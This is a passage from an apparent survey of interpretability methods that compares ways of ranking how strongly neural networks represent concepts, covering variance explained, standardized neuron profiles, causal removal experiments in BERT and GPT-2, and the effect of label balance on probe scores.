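A concept can also take up more of the activations because it has more possible values. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to answer questions about sentences from a small English grammar. In the activations just before the output, the identity of a noun explained much more variance than whether the noun was singular or plural, and the sentence's emotional tone, with three values, explained more than its tense, with two. They think this is reasonable in retrospect, since every possible answer has its own output unit. More labels also leave room for more variation, because the averages for k labels can differ along as many as k − 1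 directions. The number of labels therefore affects the network itself, as well as distorting comparisons in accuracy and in bits.

The order of a model's outputs also had an effect. Lampinen and colleagues gave other transformers a string of letters as input and had them output eight of its features one after another, in an order randomized across 128 datasets. In the last layer of the decoder, which generates the answers, features that were output earlier explained more variance. In the encoder, which processes the input, the order had little effect.

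The ranking can reverse between architectures. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to name an object's color, texture and shape, with ten possibilities for each. In plain convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, color explained the most variance. In ResNets, which add connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, shape explained the most, although color was still the easiest feature to learn and shape the slowest. When they added two more objects to each image and reduced each label to two possible values, color and texture explained more variance than shape in the ResNets too.

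Rankings also differed between parts of one transformer. For strings of nested brackets, nesting depth explained the most variance in the encoder, and the type of the first bracket explained the most near the output. Anyone claiming that a network represents one of these more strongly therefore has to specify the layer.

### Size and computational role

Based on these results, Lampinen and colleagues warn against treating variance as a sign of importance. They define a feature's computational role as what the feature, once computed, contributes to the output. Each feature in these experiments determines one answer, so they all have the same role, but their shares of the variance differ greatly.

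The shares changed with the position of an answer in the output and the order of training, as well as with difficulty. One could argue that a harder feature plays a different role because the network has to do more to compute it. They accept that the boundary is partly a matter of convention. But position and training order don't make a feature harder to compute or alter what the network should report about it.

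They also checked that the network used the weakly represented feature. In a trained network, they calculated the gap vector δ for each feature and added multiples of it to the activations. Moving the activations along the easy feature's vector could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing any answer about the hard feature. The hard feature's vector worked the same way but required much smaller changes. If we ranked the features by how much a change of a given size affects behavior, the hard feature would come first.

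The difference in size is still real, and it matters when activations are simplified. Many methods keep only the top principal components, the directions of greatest variance. With the top two, the network's outputs were still perfectly accurate for the easy feature, but they stayed at chance for the hard one until at least four components were kept. Lampinen and colleagues expect a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned features. Sparse autoencoders are trained to reduce squared error, and reproducing whatever varies most reduces it most.

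Size also affects what a later classifier learns. When two features predicted a new label reliably and equally well, classifiers trained on the activations relied mostly on the easy one. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) gives a related explanation of why a language model may fail to recall a fact in one language after learning it in another. It proposes that language identity takes up more of the representation when it is informative and easy to recognize, and that the model's knowledge then separates by language.

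In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues consider whether "bias" is the right word for differences that have real effects, and keep it because the differences bias researchers' conclusions. They also doubt that a better metric would be enough. The last hidden layer of the two-feature network has 64 dimensions, but only two of them can affect the two outputs. A measure that ignored size and counted every direction equally would give the other 62 as much weight as those two.

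Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system built this way could use a concept at every step, even though the concept's label would explain practically none of the variance in its internal states. There is no known reason for ordinary networks to work this way, and such computation is very slow, but the example shows that a system can rely heavily on a concept that explains little of the variance in its activations.

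### Small shares in language models

The networks in these experiments are tiny and compute only a few features. In a language model, a single concept usually explains far less of the variance. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) learned a direction that tracks a score for states of mind and measured it in five text representations. The direction explained only 1.6% to 4.8% of the total variance, but this was more than any of 500 random directions explained.

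Sparse autoencoders give similar reason for caution, because how selectively a feature responds to a concept is a poor guide to how much of the activation it accounts for. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to study how a language model decides which name should complete a sentence. The full autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance at the position where the model answers. The fifteen features that responded selectively to names explained 30.7%. The most selective of them explained only 3.4%, whereas the single feature with the largest magnitude explained 25%.

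A careful design can make shares easier to compare. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, studied words that occur in more than one grammatical class, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They write the average vector of word i in class c as

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

Here μ is the overall average, α(i) is what the word contributes in every class, β(c) is what the class contributes to every word, and γ(i, c) is specific to the combination. The size of α, β or γ is its squared length divided by the sum of all three squared lengths, so the sizes sum to 1. To remove noise, each part is estimated on two halves of the data and the two estimates are multiplied, so that only what the halves have in common counts.

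All three sizes come from the same vectors and the same texts, which is rarely true when researchers compare two concepts. But they describe what the network learned, which can differ from what was in its training data. In small networks trained on artificial languages, the combination took up a larger share when the hidden layer was wider. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer could develop a small combination part even when the language contained none, which purely linear networks cannot do. In runs of nonlinear networks on such languages, this part was statistically distinguishable from zero 45% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

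### A unit for each neuron

Variance explained adds up the activations as they are, so neurons that vary a lot dominate the total. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, instead measures each neuron in units of its own ordinary variation. The concepts are pieces of the programming language Python, such as the for loop or the function len, and the model is OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 neurons. Each concept's profile takes four steps:

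1. Generate 720 prompts that contain the construct in its normal role. The names, the nesting, the length and the surrounding code vary at rates taken from a collection of 253,398 public Python files.
2. Generate another 720 prompts in which the same token has a different role, such as the word "for" inside a comment.
3. Run the model on ordinary code to find each neuron's average activation, μ₀, and its spread, σ₀, for each kind of position in a prompt.
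4. Convert every activation x into z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀, and subtract the average z on the second set of prompts from the average on the first.

The profile has one number for each neuron. A value of 2 means the neuron's response to the construct's role exceeds its response to the token alone by twice its usual spread.

Wilam then generates a second batch of prompts from the same specification and computes the profile again. The noise unit is the distance between the two profiles, √(2(1 − cos)), where cos is the cosine between them. The median cosine was 0.986, so new prompts changed the profiles very little. Wilam also shuffles the labels of the two sets of prompts for 31 constructs. The real profiles were at least seven times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

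The same experiment shows why a probe could not measure this. Wilam trained linear probes to tell a construct in its role from the same token out of its role. On the untrained model, their median accuracy was 65%. After 4 billion tokens of training, only 0.2% of the total, the median was 99.8%. Accuracy was at least 99% for around 146 of the 164 constructs tested, and the lowest was 90%. Because almost every score was close to 100%, accuracy cannot rank the 169 constructs that Wilam studied, the model's layers or the stages of its training. AUROC had the same problem, with a median of 1.000.

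Saturation also hides differences that show up in the profiles. Probes distinguish the "for" of a loop from the "for" of a list comprehension (a compact way of building a list), and other pairs of this kind, with a median accuracy of 99.9%. That accuracy doesn't show how much the two uses of "for" have in common. In the profiles, about a quarter of the 5% of neurons that respond most to one are also among the 5% that respond most to the other. This overlap would be 5% by chance and 87% for two batches of prompts about the same loop.

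Measuring neurons in their own units creates another difficulty, because the units change during training. The table follows several measures through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B. The last row comes from an experiment with 16 constructs whose grammar fixes a later token, such as the colon after a loop's header. Wilam removed the 5% of neurons that respond most to a construct and recorded how much the model's loss on that token rose, compared with removing random neurons. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

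| Measure | 4 billion tokens | 84 billion | 2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, median | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Size of the for-loop profile, raw activations | 184.5 | 143.0 | 96.0 |
| Size of the for-loop profile, neurons' own spreads | 239.6 | 270.9 | 251.5 |
| Extra loss after removal, median in nats | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Measured in raw activations, the for loop shrinks to about half its early size during training. Measured relative to each neuron's ordinary spread, σ₀, it grows and then falls back a little, because σ₀ also shrinks. Across the 169 constructs, the raw size fell for 148 and the standardized size rose for 144. The choice of unit therefore determines whether a concept became stronger or weaker, even for the same concept, model and prompts. Wilam concludes that researchers should track size in raw units.

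*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) reports that the loss on these fixed tokens reached its floor within the first 4% of training. After that, the removal results show the model depending more and more on the neurons that carried each construct, while the raw size of the response typically fell. This supports the warning of Lampinen and colleagues in a real language model, although the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.70 nats for the final value. The neurons carrying each construct also kept changing, and by the end of training only 14% of those in a typical set from the 84-billion-token mark still belonged to it.

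Profiles of two constructs are harder to compare than profiles of one construct at two times, because a profile's size depends on the contrasting prompts as well as on the model. At layer 12, the profile's size is 72.6 for `while` loops and 50.5 for `for` loops. Part of the `while` profile reflects comparisons such as "x < 3", which appear in all of the contrasting prompts but in 69% of the prompts with real loops. Wilam could correct this kind of mismatch for `for` loops but not for `while` loops.

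The noise unit doesn't provide a common scale either, because each construct has its own. By the formula above, the unit is about eight times as large for the constant None, whose two profiles have a cosine of 0.877, as for the assignment operator ":=", whose cosine is 0.998. The same change in a profile would count as one unit for None and about eight for the operator. Wilam uses the unit to decide whether a change exceeds the noise, and it is useful for that.

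### Standardized gaps

Another way to avoid the ceiling on accuracy is to divide the gap between two groups by the spread within them. Cohen's d does this for any score:

d = (average with the concept − average without it) / standard deviation within the groups

If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the best cut-off labels 84% of examples correctly at d = 2, 98% at d = 4 and 99.9% at d = 6. The measure can therefore still distinguish between concepts whose accuracies are all close to 100%.

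*Don't Ask* (2026), which compares language models' numerical ratings of their own states with their activations, uses d to choose a layer. For each concept, such as wellbeing, it prompts a model to adopt two opposite poles and takes the difference between the average activations. It divides this difference by the variance of each coordinate, because in Gemma 3 a few coordinates with very large variance would otherwise dominate. It then picks the layer where d between the two poles is largest. This compares one concept across layers, so the poles and the texts stay the same. The largest d would be a poor basis for ranking concepts, because picking the highest of many values overstates d for each concept.

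The standardized gap, Cohen's d, measures how clearly the activations separate the two groups, as a probe does, while variance explained measures how far apart the groups are relative to the total variation in the layer. In the example with two activations, suppose we add noise to both, with three times the spread on the first. The gap on the first is also three times as long, so d is the same for both concepts, but the first concept still explains nine times as much of the variance.

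One way to compare models is to divide by the overall size of their activations. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds a concept's direction to a model's activations to see whether the output changes. Researchers usually report the size of this push in raw units, but larger models have longer activation vectors, so the same push is weaker in a larger model. The study therefore sets each push to a fixed fraction of the vector's length. This makes the size of the push comparable between models, but equal pushes can still affect two concepts differently.

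### Concept Energy

Wang and colleagues, whose control scores for 12 concepts came up earlier, propose a measure based on the training loss. The gradient of the loss at a layer is a vector that shows how a small change in each activation would alter the error in predicting the next token. Concept Energy measures whether this vector points along the directions that a probe uses for a concept. Let π be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the probe's directions, averaged over many texts. If the probe uses k directions out of d, random directions would have an expected share of k/d. They define

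engagement = log₂ (π / (k/d))

Concept Energy = engagement for the real labels − engagement for the control labels

A value of 1 means that the share, relative to chance, is twice as large for the real concept as for its control.

In 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, a concept's energy usually first peaked before probe selectivity rose most steeply. This was the order for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. But the order depends on how the timing of energy is defined. The point at which half of the total positive energy had accumulated came before the steepest rise in selectivity for only 4 concepts in each model. For most of the classification tasks, energy fell after its peak while the probe's performance stayed high, so the two measures differ.

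Concept Energy measures how sensitive the loss is along certain directions. Wang and colleagues warn that it doesn't show that a model relies on a concept. A model that has learned a concept well may have little left to gain along those directions, so a low value late in training could mean that the model has mastered the concept or never needed it.

Even with the logarithm and the random baseline, Concept Energy depends on the number of directions in a concept's probe, so it isn't a common scale for different concepts. Suppose one direction receives 16 times the average share of the gradient and all the others receive the average. For a yes-or-no concept whose probe uses exactly that direction, the engagement is 4. For a part-of-speech probe with 15 directions, including that one, it is only 1, because the other 14 lower the average. Wang and colleagues found that the shape of the part-of-speech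 curve hardly changed when they kept at least 4 of the 15 directions. That supports their use of the measure to follow one concept through training, which doesn't require comparing values between concepts.

### Whether two concepts share a unit

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) defines a unit that applies to every concept. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that the network allocates to it. It runs from 0 to 1, and the total across features cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In the simple networks the paper studies, training allocates capacity according to how much each feature reduces the loss, so capacity is also linked to importance. But many features end up with either no capacity or a full dimension, so capacity has a ceiling, as probe accuracy does. The easy and hard features of Lampinen and colleagues would probably both have a capacity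 of 1, since changing one didn't affect the network's answers about the other.

Variance explained is most defensible as a common unit when both concepts are measured on the same texts. The total variance is then the same for both, so activations that vary for unrelated reasons cannot change the ranking. If both labels are also yes-or-no and equally balanced, the ranking depends only on the distance between the mean "yes" and "no" activations for each concept. The labels should also be statistically independent, because otherwise the same variance counts towards both concepts.

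The experiments of Abdelwahab and colleagues don't meet these conditions. The texts about ambition and democracy are in separate datasets, each with its own total variance, so a larger share for democracy might only mean that the democracy texts differ less from one another in other ways. A fair comparison would need a single set of texts labeled for both concepts, with all four combinations equally common. If democracy then had the longer gap at layer 15, we could say that it changes the activations there more than ambition does, and that a larger push is needed to move from the average activation for texts without it to the average for texts with it.

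## The causal view: how much behavior depends on the concept

A concept can account for much of the variation in a layer without affecting what the network does. On the causal view, a network represents one concept more than another only if more of its behavior depends on the first concept than on the second. Researchers test this by removing or changing each concept inside the network and measuring how the output changes. Unlike the other approaches, this one can measure both concepts in the same unit, the drop in performance on a single task. Bits of information about democracy and about ambition, by contrast, measure uncertainty about different labels.

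### Decodable, usable and used

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". The group, which includes the philosopher Rosa Cao, distinguishes three conceptions:

- Representation as information. Any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it, so your heart rate represents your level of excitement.
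- Representation as usable. The state must also hold information relevant to the system's goals, or hold it in a format that later stages could read. Linear probes test for this.
- Representation as used. The state must actually affect what the system does next.

Suppose someone watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about the direction of single dots or clusters, but perhaps only some influence the judgment. Neuroscientists say that the brain area MT represents motion partly because interfering with it changes monkeys' decisions on such tasks. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) hold that calling neural activity a representation implies that downstream neurons use its information in a way that contributes to behavior.

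The argument for this requirement is that a state with no effect can't help explain how a system performs its task, however easily a probe can read it. But Baker and colleagues don't consider the third conception more correct than the others. An engineer who adapts a trained network to a new task needs the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it.

### Does use come in degrees?

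*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding) applies the requirement to language models. It proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the network uses that information for its task, and they can misrepresent it. For example, a model might reject "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb.

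Her test for whether a network uses a property is to alter the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about that property, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay the same. If the network uses the property, its output should get worse in an expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the alteration makes the two equally likely, the model was using the subject's grammatical number. If the model switches to "was" instead, the alteration probably disturbed something else.

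This test gives a yes-or-no answer. For Harding, a larger drop in performance is stronger evidence that the network uses the property, which is different from evidence that it uses the property more. One can still define a degree of dependence:

dependence on Z = performance with intact activations − performance with Z removed

How much a model's behavior depends on a concept varies with the task, and Harding's notion of representation is also relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the criteria makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. The same objection applies to ranking concepts by how much behavior depends on them, since a model might depend more on a noun's number when it predicts the next verb and more on emotional tone when it classifies reviews.

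### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured this kind of dependence in BERT. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's final vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the directions that this classifier ignores. If W holds its weights and P is the projection, then W P h = 0 for every vector h.
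3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the remaining vectors to BERT's output step and measure how often it still predicts the correct word.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors, to see how much damage any removal of that size would do.

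The table gives the results in percent. The intact model scored 94% because the text it received included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Labels | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
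| Type of named entity | 19 | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 2 | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 2 | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the output step doesn't depend on. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information slightly improves word prediction. Earlier layers may still use it, because in a version of the experiment that hid the word BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers made the predictions worse.

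Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't track importance across the six properties, with a rank correlation of 0.085. This is weaker evidence because it depends on using raw accuracy. If we first subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, the rank correlation between probe score and damage is 0.77. That figure isn't reliable either. When a property has many labels, guessing is less accurate, so the probe can improve on it more. The method also removes more directions for that property, which increases the damage.

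The ranking by damage is no more stable. Removing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 87 points, more than removing any other property. Subtracting the damage from random removal leaves only 5 points, which puts dependency labels fourth, behind fine parts of speech (44), coarse parts of speech (28) and named entities (9). But this correction is biased against dependency labels. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors at random already cuts accuracy to 12%, so the corrected damage could not exceed 12 points.

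The same problem produces an implausible ranking when the word is hidden. Removing fine parts of speech then lowers performance by 51 points, and removing coarse ones lowers it by 24. After subtracting the effect of random damage, the drops are 19 points for fine and 21 for coarse, so coarse parts of speech rank higher. But a fine tag, such as "plural noun", nearly always determines the coarse one, so removing the fine tags should do at least as much harm. Elazar and colleagues decline to say that one property matters more than another, because their method erases a different amount for each.

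One of their experiments does support a ranking. They removed one distinction at a time, such as determiners (words like "the" and "a") against all other words, and ran 60 rounds of removal for each. When the word was hidden, accuracy fell by 5.9 points for determiners, 3.9 for punctuation, 1.4 for verbs and 1.2 for nouns, while random removal lowered it by at most 0.9. The texts, the number of labels and the number of rounds were the same each time, so BERT's predictions on these texts probably depended more on whether the hidden word was a determiner than on whether it was a noun.

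When Elazar and colleagues removed information about coarse parts of speech from BERT's representations, the model predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a". Its word-prediction accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Part of the reason for this difference is that English has few determiners and thousands of nouns, so knowing that a word is a determiner nearly identifies it. The measured dependence on parts of speech therefore varies with the mix of words in the test text.

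### Removing attention heads from GPT-2

Li and colleagues tried to remove the same amount of the network for each property they tested. They removed attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, of which GPT-2 has 144. For each of five properties, they searched for the 96 heads that best preserved GPT-2's ability to predict it. They then deleted those 96 from the original network and measured its loss on Wikipedia text. The table compares the accuracy of their prompting method with the increase in loss, in nats.

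| Property | Accuracy (%) | Increase in loss | Increase beyond random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3 | 3.79 | 0.27 |
| Type of named entity | 93.8 | 4.22 | 0.70 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 90.5 | 3.97 | 0.45 |
| Type of phrase | 86.7 | 3.75 | 0.23 |
| Role of a phrase in an event | 85.5 | 3.62 | 0.10 |

Parts of speech rank first by probing accuracy and third by damage, but the other four properties keep the same order on both measures, and the rank correlation is 0.7. Li and colleagues nonetheless conclude that probing accuracy doesn't reflect importance. Subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common label from each probing accuracy lowers the correlation to 0.1, whereas the same correction raised it in BERT. With only five or six properties, neither experiment can establish how closely decodability and dependence are related.

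Most of the damage here also comes from the size of the removal. Deleting 96 random heads raises the loss from 3.42 to 6.94 nats, which is equivalent to going from a choice among about 31 equally likely tokens to a choice among about 1,000. The experiment therefore compares properties using networks that hardly work. Any two sets of 96 heads out of 144 also share at least 48, so at least half of the heads removed for one property are also removed for any other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a property's heads may remove other information too, but they still treat the loss as an indicator of relative importance.

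### Decodable and used information

A recent method looks for use without removing anything. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, studied membership signals, which are signs that a particular text was in a model's training data. At each layer, they measured how well the activations predict the next token of a known text, such as the solution to a mathematics problem:

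decodable information = loss without activations − loss of a linear probe

used information = loss without activations − loss of the model's own output step

The loss without activations comes from a forecaster that uses only token frequencies. Used information is measured by applying the model's final output step directly to the layer, as Yuan and colleagues did with the logit lens. Both scores estimate usable information, but the family V is a single fixed function for used information and all linear probes for the other score. Because that function is fixed, used information can be negative, as it was in the early layers.

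They then trained the language model Tulu2-7B on competition mathematics and compared how the scores changed for problems inside and outside the training set. Ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions raised both scores more for the training problems. They also used a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model for reconstructing a text, to reveal whether the text was in its training data. This method generally lowered used information, but less for the training problems. In one version, the difference at the final layer was 0.18 nats on one set of problems and 0.20 on another. Decodable information showed no comparable difference, so a linear probe alone would have missed most of the effect.

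Here, "used" means that the output step can read the information from a layer, not that the output would change without it, so the term has a weaker meaning than in Harding's test. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B with rewards that depended almost entirely on the final answer. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on 64 training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 similar held-out problems. Yet the difference in used information was only 0.03 nats, compared with 0.18 after fine-tuning. The score covers only the tokens of one written solution, and a model can learn to reach the right answer in other ways.

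The causal evidence came from swapping activations between the original model and the one trained by reinforcement learning. On one set of problems, the difference between training problems and the rest emerged between layers 8 and 20. All of these comparisons concern one target in different models, layers or groups of texts. The score used would be hard to extend to rank ambition against democracy, because the output step predicts tokens and has no output for either concept.

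### Incomplete removal and side damage

Removing a concept can make it look less important than it is. The projection method removes only what linear classifiers can find. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe can still predict the property afterwards, and later layers may be able to recover it too. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points after removal from a higher layer.

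A network may also be able to get the right answer from either of two concepts that always agree. Removing one doesn't lower its accuracy, so each has a dependence of zero, although removing both would reduce accuracy to chance. A low score therefore shows only that the network performs about as well without the concept when everything else is intact.

Side damage has the opposite effect. The directions that predict one property often carry information about others, especially when there are many directions. If the counts in the BERT experiment are taken at face value, the 738 dimensions removed for dependency labels and the 585 removed for fine-grained parts of speech must have at least 555 in common, so removing one property removes most of the other.

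Elazar and colleagues checked whether removing a property also destroyed other information by giving the output step the correct labels for that property and retraining it. Word accuracy recovered completely for coarse parts of speech but reached only 74% for dependency labels, so the removal in that case had destroyed other information that the labels couldn't replace.

Harding argues that the projection method is stronger than necessary, because it makes linear probes completely uncertain about a property, while her test requires only that they become less certain. She suggests changing the activations gradually and adding a penalty whenever probes for other properties change their predictions. If two properties are closely correlated, it may be impossible to make probes for one less certain without changing the predictions of probes for the other. In that case, she says, it may be indeterminate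 which of the two the activations represent, and there would be no basis for ranking them.

### Steering and the size of a push

Researchers can also steer the model by adding the concept's direction to the activations instead of removing the concept. This avoids erasing hundreds of dimensions, but researchers have to choose how far to push. For example, in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, the hard feature has a larger effect per unit of push than the easy one. If we measured each push as a fraction of the gap between a feature's two average activations, the two features would probably have about equal effects, because moving halfway across either gap should bring the network to the point where its answer changes.

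Some concepts may have no single direction to steer along. Dai and colleagues estimated a direction for training-set membership from the difference between average activations on texts inside and outside the training set, then repeated the estimate on resampled texts. The estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 after fine-tuning, but only 0.44 to 0.54 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore left no stable direction for steering, even though it had changed the model's output differently for texts inside and outside the training set. Low steerability is thus weak evidence that behavior doesn't depend on a concept. A stable direction doesn't guarantee a strong effect either. Adding the fine-tuned model's direction at one layer gave a membership test an AUROC of 0.56, which was not a significant improvement, and adding it at four layers raised the AUROC to only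 0.60.

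## Do rankings survive changes in entropy, label balance and test texts?

When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT, the drop in performance depended partly on how many determiners the test text contained. Probe scores also depend on the examples. A researcher can make a concept rarer in the test set, or choose different texts to represent its absence, without changing the network. If two concepts then swap ranks, the original ranking partly reflected the choice of examples.

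### Two concepts and six scores

Suppose half of the test texts contain concept A and 5% contain concept B. A probe for A correctly classifies 90% of the texts that contain A (its sensitivity) and 90% of the texts that don't (its specificity). A probe for B has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%.

In 10,000 texts, the probe for B correctly flags 475 of the 500 that contain B and wrongly flags 475 of the other 9,500. It makes 500 errors, so its accuracy is 95%. Always answering "no" would be equally accurate, because it would be wrong only on the 500 texts that contain B.

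Its answers do carry information, however. If π is the share of texts that contain the concept and q is the share of yes answers, the information in bits is

I = H(q) − [π H(sensitivity) + (1 − π) H(specificity)]

where H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no split with proportions x and 1 − x. This gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits for A and 0.453 − 0.286 = 0.167 bits for B. The table adds other scores, including precision, which is the share of yes answers that are correct.

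| Score | A, in 50% of texts | B, in 5% of texts | B, in 50% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gain over always guessing the commoner label | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Information in bits | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Information divided by label entropy | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When 5% of the texts contain B, B ranks first on accuracy, balanced accuracy and information divided by entropy, and A ranks first on the other three scores. For the last column, we balance B's test set by randomly discarding 9,000 of the 9,500 texts without B. The probe still classifies about 95% of each group correctly, but the information rises from 0.17 to 0.71 bits and B ranks first on every score. B ranks above A on information in bits once about 23% of the texts contain B.

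The estimate of 0.71 bits is correct only if the researcher adjusts the probe's forecasts to the balanced test set. When B is rare, a yes answer means a 50% chance that B is present, and after balancing it means a 95% chance. For a linear probe, the researcher can make this correction by adding ln 19 (about 2.9) to the constant b. If the researcher balances the test set but keeps the old forecasts, the estimate is only 0.29 bits, and A ranks first again.

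B also ranks first if we make A as rare as B, with 0.17 bits to A's 0.12. Randomly reversing one in 18 of the B probe's answers would give it exactly the A probe's error rates. So when A and B are equally common, the B probe's answers are at least as informative as the A probe's, and at least as useful for any decision with the same payoffs. This also holds if we match "present" for one concept with "absent" for the other, because each probe is equally accurate whether its concept is present or absent. In this example, then, there is a good sense in which B is easier to read than A, and the ranking in bits reverses because B is rare.

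### What the five views predict

Usable information depends on label entropy by design. Someone who already expects B to be absent has little left to learn, and 0.17 bits correctly measures how much the probe tells them. Someone monitoring ordinary text with the probe would also want to know that half of its alarms are false. The balanced figure is better for measuring how well the activations separate texts with B from texts without it.

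If no text appears twice, a control probe for B would answer "no" every time and reach 95% accuracy, so B's selectivity would be zero. The ranking also depends on how the scores are normalized. Dividing information by entropy favors B, but dividing the gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain favors A, with 0.80 for A and 0 for B.

The internal view also predicts a change. Variance explained contains the factor p(1 − p), which rises from 0.0475 to 0.25 when we balance B. Causal scores are usually averages over texts, so they rise too. Suppose removing B from the network raises its loss by 2 nats on texts that contain B and has no effect on other texts. The average rise is 0.1 nats when 5% of the texts contain B and 1 nat when half of them do.

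Skeptics are right that the ranking can change without any change in the network. But B ranks higher whenever both concepts have the same label proportion, so the example is a reason to fix the proportions before comparing concepts. It doesn't show that the comparison is meaningless.

### Scores that ignore label balance

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls a score prevalence-invariant if it doesn't depend on label balance. To compute a score, we count how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. A prevalence-invariant score stays the same when all the counts for one true label are multiplied by any positive number. Balanced accuracy meets this definition, but accuracy and macro F1, a popular average of scores for each label, do not. Opitz also proves that balanced accuracy equals the accuracy the classifier would have if every label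 were equally common.

*We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) simulates a classifier that is given the correct label with a fixed probability and otherwise guesses labels in proportion to their frequency. When that probability is 50%, the classifier's accuracy is 75% on evenly split labels and 95% on labels split 95 to 5, but its balanced accuracy is 75% in both cases.

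Changing the label balance doesn't change AUROC either, because AUROC compares each positive example with each negative one, and extra copies of the negatives leave the share of correct comparisons unchanged. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) started with 100 positive and 100 negative scores, then repeated every negative 99 times, which lowered the share of positives from 50% to 1%. AUROC stayed at 0.866, but average precision, which summarizes precision over all cut-offs, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

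For the refusal probe from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, balancing the labels lowers accuracy but raises the information in the probe's answers. When refusals make up 27% of the examples, its yes-or-no answers carry 0.38 bits. If we weight refusals and wrong answers equally, accuracy falls by 2 points and the information rises to 0.46 bits.

Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't depend on label balance, but they have other limits. Guessing blindly among k labels gives a balanced accuracy of 1/k, so a score of 50% is chance for a yes-or-no concept but far above chance for 45 parts of speech. AUROC doesn't measure whether a probe's probabilities are accurate. Baygin and colleagues compared three sets of forecasts that ranked the examples identically but differed in confidence. All three had an AUROC of 0.825, while their log-loss ranged from 0.477 to 0.547 nats.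 Two concepts could therefore have the same AUROC but different scores in bits.

Rarity also makes a balance-invariant score less precise. With 1,000 test texts, only 50 contain B, so the sensitivity estimate for B has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, more than half of B's lead over A.

### Balance in the probing data and in the training data

Researchers choose the label proportions in their probing data. For example, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) probes whether a model will follow the system's instruction or the user's when the two conflict. The researchers discarded examples of the more common outcome to get an even split.

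Proportions can also come from an existing dataset, and the proportion for one concept may vary widely between datasets. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares Pascal and ADE20k, two labeled image collections used to study vision models. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, so a perfect dog probe would score 0.53 bits on Pascal and 0.05 on ADE20k. Chairs are about equally common in both, at 13.5% and 16.7%. On ADE20k, a chair probe that captured only a tenth of the available information would still score higher than a perfect dog probe.

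How often a concept occurred in the training data affects the network itself, as it did for the rare features Lampinen and colleagues studied. Balancing the probing data doesn't remove this effect, and it shouldn't. If Llama represents democracy more clearly than ambition because its training data contained more about democracy, the difference between the two representations is still real. To find out whether one concept is easier for a network to learn, a researcher would have to control the training data as well.

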